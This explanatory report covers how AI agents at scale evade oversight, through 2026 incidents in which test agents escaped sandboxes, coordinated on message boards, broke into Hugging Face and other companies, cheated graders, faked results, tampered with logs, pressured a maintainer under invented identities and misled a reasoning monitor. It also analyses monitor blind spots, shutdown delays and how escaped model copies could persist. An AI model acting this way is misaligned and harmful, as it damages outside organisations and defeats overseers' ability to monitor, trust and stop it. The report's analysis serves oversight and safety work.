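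These were simulated offices, but similar things happen in real use. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked one of OpenAI's coding agents, also running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up a single project folder. A second agent working under it deleted most of the user's home directory.

An agent can also remember its instructions but give too much weight to its own part of the job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent assigned to verify answers might reject every answer that leaves the slightest doubt, so the group never finishes.

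Drift can pass from one agent to the next. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favor low emissions instead. Nearly all the recent models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps. When they took over from an older model that had drifted, several continued in its direction, and across all the tests only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The fresh agents in Vaid's experiment may have inherited less drift because they had only notes, while these models had the older model's full history.

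Long assignments make steering harder even with one agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and published the results. OpenAI paused the model's use, trained it to retain instructions for longer, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

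When several people give orders, agents can follow their instructions perfectly and still end up in conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies mistook each other for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, but in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

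### More output than people can read

People can correct most of these problems if they notice them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed somebody to step in at least once. A research company with 100 researchers and 5,000 assistants running around the clock would have 150 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

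At 60 tokens a second, one assistant writes almost four million words a day. A person reading 240 words a minute can read about 115,000 words in eight hours, so the company would need 34 full-time readers for each assistant, or about 170,000 in all. Reading only a 500-word report on each job would take 260 people, and they would learn only what the assistants put in the reports.

Twenty reviewers could read about 8 percent of the reports. If 100 reports in a day contain the same error, the chance that the reviewers read none of them is less than one in a thousand, so sampling is a good way to find flaws that the copies share, provided those flaws show up in ordinary work. It is a poor way to catch rare failures, because a single bad report has a 92 percent chance of going unread.

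### What AI monitors cost and what they miss

The assistants write more than people can read, so other AI systems must supervise them. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the models being watched, though the share varies a great deal by type of work. At that rate, chips that could run 6,000 assistants without monitoring can run 5,000 with it. This is cheap compared with paying human readers, partly because language models process text much faster than they write it.

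The estimate covers computing but not the staff who handle the alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the company's jobs, the staff get 600 false alarms a day. A one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 17 days, so they would look into about 10,000 false alarms for each one.

The more basic worry is that a monitor will miss the same things the assistant gets wrong. Vaid's results are reassuring, since the AI reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats ran the same model as the agents it was reviewing. But those cheats broke an explicit rule and were easy to recognize in the code. On questions that need judgment, AI systems are much less independent of one another.

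In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the formula for averaging estimates makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People disagree about some of these questions, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable answers. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, among three models that forecast real events. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

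Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, suggest that this helps less than people hope. They had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

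*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose an assistant and its monitor each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1 percent. In one set of tests, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both would accept 4.2 percent of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3 percent if they came from different ones. A monitor from a different family therefore helps a little, but only if it is equally good. If it accepts 20 percent of false claims, both would accept 5.1 percent, which is worse than with the monitor from the same family. In the actual tests, mixing families barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, and slightly raised it with one of the two methods.

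Judging fixed claims is simpler than watching an agent at work, and Gorbett and colleagues think that errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges what another has written. A company with the strongest model on the market therefore has to choose between a copy of that model, which is the most capable monitor available but has the same blind spots, and a different model, which will probably miss more.

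## What did the agent break-ins of 2026 show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into another company's systems and then took control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute also disclosed that agents had acted against real organizations during tests. People disagree about what these cases prove, because some of the agents defeated working barriers and others met none.

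### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so the service became an unofficial message board. By May 26, agents had used it to help one another reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May.

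On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using a message board. OpenAI reports that its on-call staff advised against stopping the test, or at least saw no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The company says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it about a week earlier.

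The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agent proves it got in by retrieving a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Within about 20 hours, some were exchanging messages again. Late on July 8, an agent started what became the main message board, and soon afterward it concluded that its task was impossible. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one.

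The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that a grader would check this, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some hoped to learn more about the grader from data stored on Hugging Face.

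One agent obtained working Hugging Face logins on July 10. Early the next day, agents got into the company's systems, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

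Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

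Meanwhile, agents were getting further into OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, they gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers, and a security alert the same day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, ten weeks after the first note.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one.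 They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small pieces missing.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions in advance. Nearly all the evidence came from July 7 to 13, so it left out the first boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI itself. The investigators could not examine how well the safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

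The investigators' report gives a detailed account of one week, but their access depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they worry that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

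The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, one person reading 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than fifty working years to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the last visit could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, it could read the same amount of text once in less than seven minutes.

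Sol's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained serious mistakes. Sol missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, and it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

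Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. This matters more for the agents' motives, where they had to rely much more on Sol's judgment, than for the number of agents and messages, which they could get largely from simple text searches.

### What the agents did together

The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for security flaws, others searched for logins, and a few mostly coordinated. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. While this second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

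Within days, the agents had set up mailboxes, rules for claiming and vetoing work, and digital signatures to prove who had written a message. They added the signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But they often coordinated poorly. They sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied.

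Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The clearest example involves the grader. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader handles that answer. But agents near the end of their budgets could use the board to arrange for the others to receive information about the grading after the senders had stopped. One of these attempts revealed part of the command that started the grader.

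Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Other agents pressured them to do so, especially if they already believed the grader would disqualify them. One agent with a large budget left decided to take part after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent working alone could not have learned anything after its run ended, however fast it was, so the number of agents did add a new ability here. But the ability was modest. By July 13, the group still had not found a general way to fool the grader, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

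Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had decided that it should not harm real systems, but carried on after a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This is consistent with Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads.

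A few agents declined to take part. One concluded that the activity was malicious, and OpenAI found others that left the board for similar reasons. When an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, the agent that had found the Hugging Face logins vetoed the idea because it meant manipulating a real person.

No agent told a human about the attack. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and these decided that it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it. An obvious way to report problems might have exposed the attack earlier, but only if at least one agent had used it.

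### Why the agents did it

The investigators had Sol classify why 100 agents joined the attack. All 100 had joined during the hour when the most new agents arrived, and each could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or logins | 66 |
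| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the grader seemed to be the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30. The investigators did not check the individual classifications closely, but the messages on the board also suggest that the agents mostly wanted to pass a test.

Many of the agents had a task that they could not pass honestly. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, presumably because they had longer to look for a way around the problem.

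Training had made this worse. OpenAI found that one training run used in developing its internal model had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as the run went on. Anthropic later built a simplified imitation of the attack and tested eight of its production models on it. None of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating attacked it in 38 percent of runs.

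An old argument about power-seeking is that a machine with almost any goal would benefit from more access and resources, so it might seek them even if nobody gave it a reason to want power. The motives behind the Hugging Face attack support a limited version of this argument. The agents collected logins and took control of computers because they thought these might help with a test, and OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own task and looked for anything that might be useful to the group.

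But there is little evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or had plans that went beyond the test. The agent that had handed out much of the work apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to ExploitGym. At least a fifth of the agents wanted to tamper with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

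OpenAI can reduce this kind of motive by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck, which is easier than changing a system that seeks power. But it made no difference to Hugging Face that the intruders were only trying to get a good grade. They did not need to seek freedom, as Vinge's prisoner did, to break in.

### Speed, numbers and missing safeguards

Speed mattered most during the break-in itself. At about seven times human speed, an agent can do 91 hours of thinking, more than two working weeks, in 13 hours. Hugging Face's staff had to respond to hundreds of such agents over a weekend. But speed does not explain why OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in. Human intruders could also have done a great deal in nine days if nobody was watching.

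With tens of thousands of agents, a rare event became likely, and its results then spread to other agents. Only one agent had to start a board that others would find, and only one had to get into Hugging Face and explain how. Most of the 700 attackers did not need to discover anything important themselves. A break-in does not require many agents, however, since single agents running Anthropic's models also got into real companies' systems.

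OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software its customers get.

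Both findings come from OpenAI itself, after the incident. By then it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors of early July might have done worse. It describes some of the experiments with customer settings as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction, if it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, would have left about seven. They would have been much easier to deal with, but one of them might still have found the way in.

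An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face: in late May, when a team saw the messages; on June 27, when responders traced the alert; and on July 5, when it was already repairing the damage. Missing safeguards and slow responses therefore seem to have mattered more than the agents' speed or numbers, although their numbers made the consequences much worse.

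### Break-ins elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case a week after the disclosure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700 | 7, each working alone | 10, some using others' notes |
| Internet access | Blocked | Left open by mistake | Allowed |
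| Time from first intrusion or attempt to discovery | 9 days, for Hugging Face | Up to 7 months | 3 days |

Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a simulation. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. The affected firms Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

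In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. All four agents realized the company was real and kept going. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realized the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

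Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, and used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

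In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, where "harness" means the software around the model. By September, it had changed its mind. It had edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the targets were real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence to suit its task.

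That reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When the company later tested the monitor on the run, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed it only the actions and results. OpenAI's monitors rely on reading agents' reasoning, which works well when agents openly discuss an attack, as those on OpenAI's message board did, but less well when an agent has wrongly concluded that the attack is harmless.

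AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used several invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Agents also left public notes offering help to others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used these notes.

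In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in others, agents went beyond the rules even though they had everything they needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour.

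Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### A containment failure or a setup error?

It is hard to believe that the largest break-in was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The disclosures have since led the state of California to sue OpenAI.

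A more serious argument is that the companies set up their tests badly. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that OpenAI's case was more a problem of containment than of a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. McKerchar regards Anthropic's cases as the same problem. If that is right, the incidents are stronger evidence of careless operators than of how hard capable agents are to contain.

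If Anthropic had set up its tests as intended, its agents would have had no internet access, and the company believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred. For containment, those incidents were therefore setup errors, though they also revealed misaligned behavior. AISI's agents would have had internet access even if their tests had been set up as intended. Correct instructions might have prevented some of their actions, but not all, since some agents misbehaved without incorrect instructions as an excuse. AISI's main mistake was trusting the agents not to misuse their access.

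OpenAI had tested its sandbox and set it up largely as intended, but the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody had known about. This was a full containment failure, and it happened with a model comparable in size to one that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that led other agents astray. However, the problem is hard to dismiss as a rare coincidence because it kept returning. Agents had built a message board and reached the internet in May, and they did both again within about two days after OpenAI repaired the system in July. In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access.

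The incidents do not show that containing such agents is hopeless. OpenAI's agents defeated the sandbox while the monitors were off and while staff who had seen the warnings let the tests continue. Nobody has reported agents of this kind getting past a combination of a well-isolated sandbox, working monitors and people ready to stop them.

Setup errors are nevertheless part of the containment problem. A company that runs thousands of tests will set some of them up wrong, as Anthropic did for months without noticing. An ordinary program may never use an internet connection that somebody forgot to close, but an agent stuck on an impossible task tries everything it can reach. The research company with five thousand assistants should therefore assume that one of its barriers is already broken and that an assistant will find it. It should also make sure that somebody notices and can stop the assistant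 before it gets through the next barrier.

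## How quickly can people stop a running system?

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI took about two hours and 40 minutes to stop an agent that had reached the internet without permission. The alert came after 12 minutes, and nearly all the remaining time passed after someone at the company had seen it. OpenAI has since built a system that cuts off a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the delay now comes before anyone gives the order.

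### The parts of stopping time

Stopping time runs from the start of a harmful action to the moment the system halts:

stopping time = detection + acknowledgment + decision + shutdown

Detection ends when a monitor raises an alert, and acknowledgment ends when somebody responsible has seen it. People then decide whether the alert is real and serious enough to act on. Shutdown lasts from their order until the system stops.

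Suppose one of the research company's assistants starts copying a private database at 2:00 a.m. A monitor raises an alert at 2:10, and the engineer on call wakes up and reads it at 2:25. The engineer phones a manager, they agree at 3:10 to stop the assistant, and it halts a minute later, so the stopping time is 71 minutes. Halving the one-minute shutdown would save 30 seconds, while letting the engineer stop an assistant without a manager's approval could save most of the 45 minutes spent deciding.

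An automatic stop doesn't wait for a person to acknowledge the alarm and decide what to do, but it also stops jobs on false alarms. How much work is lost depends on how many assistants each alarm pauses. The company in the earlier example, with 5,000 assistants, gets 600 false alarms a day. If each one pauses a single assistant for half an hour, the company loses 300 of its 120,000 assistant-hours a day, or a quarter of one percent. But if each one pauses every assistant for that long, the assistants will hardly ever run.

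A company can therefore stop single jobs automatically, but it needs a person to decide, or a much more reliable alarm, before it stops everything. But copies of an assistant share its flaws, so pausing one may leave thousands of others about to do the same thing.

### Two and a half hours in September

The agent that got online on September 20 was part of a training run, and it used its access to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

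Detection and acknowledgment took about 15 minutes, or 9 percent of the stopping time, and decision and shutdown took the rest. If the automatic stop had worked immediately, the agent would have been online for about 12 minutes instead of 162.

Twelve minutes is much shorter than the nine days OpenAI needed in July to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The delay in September came after those twelve minutes, and people can respond faster than they did then. AISI's staff, for example, stopped all their runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

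An automatic stop that fails can be worse than none if the people who see the alert assume the software has already stopped the job. Companies can reduce this risk by triggering the stop from time to time and checking that the job ends.

OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

### From 30 minutes to 35 seconds

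OpenAI had already changed its rules once that summer, after the July attack. It stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one by one under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

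The rules that OpenAI published that month set two time limits. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags a concern. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

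The August rule rightly requires staff to stop a job if they are still unsure about it after half an hour. But if both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep running for an hour after monitoring first detects something. The rule also works only if people follow it. If it applied to the September 20 alert, the run continued for about two hours past the limit.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on September 28. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Under the guidelines, a training run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Each senior leader who reviews a safety case can also veto the run. The automatic pause would help if an engineer slept through an alert, but it would not have helped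 on September 20, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

In November OpenAI announced a rule that would have helped. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them to decide. The rule is part of *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's description of how it now handles models from training to release, as summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

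The 35-second figure is for a separate system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces as a central way to track and stop research jobs. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (Ifeng, 凤凰网, 2026) describes how it works. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks whether a job has permission before it produces more output. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, and the next request fails the check. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop instant.

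If Control Room breaks down or somebody switches it off, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore stop itself. But an ordinary fault in Control Room also halts all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models. The system covers every research job on those models, and OpenAI is extending it to others. Customer services run on separate infrastructure, where OpenAI says it can already take a model offline.

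The 30-minute August limit covers the decision to stop the agent, while the 35 seconds begins once a person or program has decided, so these rules don't cut stopping time from 30 minutes to 35 seconds. If staff took two hours to decide, Control Room would stop the agent after two hours and 35 seconds. The automatic pause probably matters more than the faster shutdown, if it works this time.

### What an agent can do before it stops

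Subjective time shows how long these intervals could be for a fast agent.

| Interval | Clock time | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay after an order to Control Room | 35 seconds | 6 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Alert to acknowledgment, September 20 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| First successful question to alert, September 20 | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 20 hours |
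| August limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Alert to manual stop, September 20 | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 250 hours |

At 100 times human speed, the agent would have had the equivalent of more than six 40-hour working weeks between the alert and the stop. Even the 35 seconds would give it the equivalent of nearly an hour to respond to the halt order.

Large models of 2026 are closer to the slower column, and they don't use their thinking very efficiently. In the two and a half hours before it was stopped, an agent that ran at 60 tokens a second and used as many tokens per task as GPT-5 would do software work that takes a person between half an hour and five and a half hours. A person might have done about as much in that time.

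The damage also depends on what the agent can reach. An agent with the right access can delete a database with one command, which takes hardly any thought. No realistic stopping time would prevent that, though backups would make it reversible. An agent may also have planned its actions before the first harmful one, while it still looked well behaved. In that case, the subjective time it has after that action is a poor measure of how well prepared it was.

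Other kinds of damage grow until somebody stops them, but their rate doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks. An agent copying files over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second can copy 3.5 gigabytes in 35 seconds and 900 gigabytes in two and a half hours. An agent that thinks ten times faster copies no more, because the connection is the limit. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software package, the damage depended on how often other people's systems installed it, and stopping the model would not have removed the package.

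The number of misbehaving assistants also matters. One assistant gets 35 seconds of running time, but if all 5,000 of the research company's assistants misbehave at the same moment, they get almost 49 hours between them, even at the speed of an ordinary model.

A short stopping time is therefore most valuable against harm that takes many steps. Breaking into a company, for example, usually involves looking around, finding a weakness, getting in and working out where to go next. Stopping the agent at any step prevents the later ones. Stopping quickly helps much less against a single irreversible act, which the agent's operator has to prevent by not giving it the necessary access.

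### Many data centers and other people's computers

Control Room works because every request passes through software that OpenAI controls. Such control is harder to arrange elsewhere. Stan, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, notes that large models run across data centers around the world, that engineers build these to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. If one site fails, another takes over its work within seconds. This keeps the service running when a cable breaks, but it also means that switching off one data center may only move the model's work to another.

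A developer can get around this by making every site ask for permission, as Control Room does, and stop when it gets no answer. But customers may then lose a service because of a network fault unrelated to safety. A developer that rents data centers also has to rely on their owners to run the check properly.

In September the agent reached the internet, but its model was still running inside OpenAI's training run. When staff ended the run, the agent could no longer think or act, though an agent in that position can leave behind programs that keep running on other machines. If an agent copied the model itself to outside computers, the developer's halt order would not stop the copy. The copy would run without Control Room's permission, and the operator of those computers would have to find it and switch it off.

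Copying a model can take only minutes. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example fills 50 gigabytes, which would take eight minutes and 20 seconds to send over the same 100-megabyte-per-second connection. That is less than the 12 minutes that passed before OpenAI's alert. A 35-second halt would interrupt the transfer only if the monitor detected the copying in time. On a connection a hundredth as fast, the transfer would take almost 14 hours, and even September's response would have been quick enough.

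In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a running AI system. They think officials would most want this option against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If the private companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to stop the system.

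If a judge took a day to issue an order to stop a system, a system thinking ten times faster than a person would have the equivalent of ten days to prepare. Even with the order, officials would have to find out where the system was running. Colgan and colleagues regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. Data centers have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

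### What an escaped copy would need

Besides the model file, an escaped copy would need chips with enough fast memory to run the model, software to run it, electricity and a network connection. It would also need somebody to pay for all this, or hardware whose owner didn't notice it running. The file may be several times larger than 50 gigabytes, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token but have to store all of them.

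A copy could try to support itself by working. GPT-5 debugs software much more cheaply than a human engineer, but its low cost depends on each chip serving many copies at once. A lone copy on a rented chip might pay seventeen times as much, or roughly $17 to $170 for work that an engineer does for $50 to $100, leaving little or no profit. It could do much better by running fifty copies and finding work for all of them, but fifty workers with no history and an unexplained bank account are easier to notice than one.

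An escaped copy could avoid these costs by stealing computing power, and the July agents had already shown they could take over other people's machines. Owners notice when their expensive chips are running work they didn't order, though perhaps not for weeks. A copy that depends on stolen machines has to keep finding new ones as owners remove it.

Recovery gets harder if the copy makes more copies. Suppose there are ten, and investigators have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all ten is only about 35 percent. If one survives and the number of copies doubles every week, there will be ten again in a little over three weeks. Investigators make lasting progress only if they remove copies faster than new ones can appear, and they may never be sure they have found the last one.

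Even after the copies are found, anyone whose systems they entered has to replace logins, rebuild machines and check software for changes. Good records make this much easier. Bu reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible and for keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterward, so that investigators can trace what happened. Such records cover only what an agent did before it left. After that, investigators depend on the logs of whoever owns the computers it moved to. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of physically locating an agent among five ways an official shutdown could fail.

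For these reasons, stopping a system before it can copy itself is far easier than recovering afterward. A company should be able to stop an agent inside its own data center in less than an hour, but once a copy is running elsewhere, the company may need longer than that just to find out whom to call.

### Who should hold the switch?

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump reassured people about dangerous AI in September 2026 by saying that we "always have something to stop them". Legislators had already begun trying to ensure that people could stop such systems.

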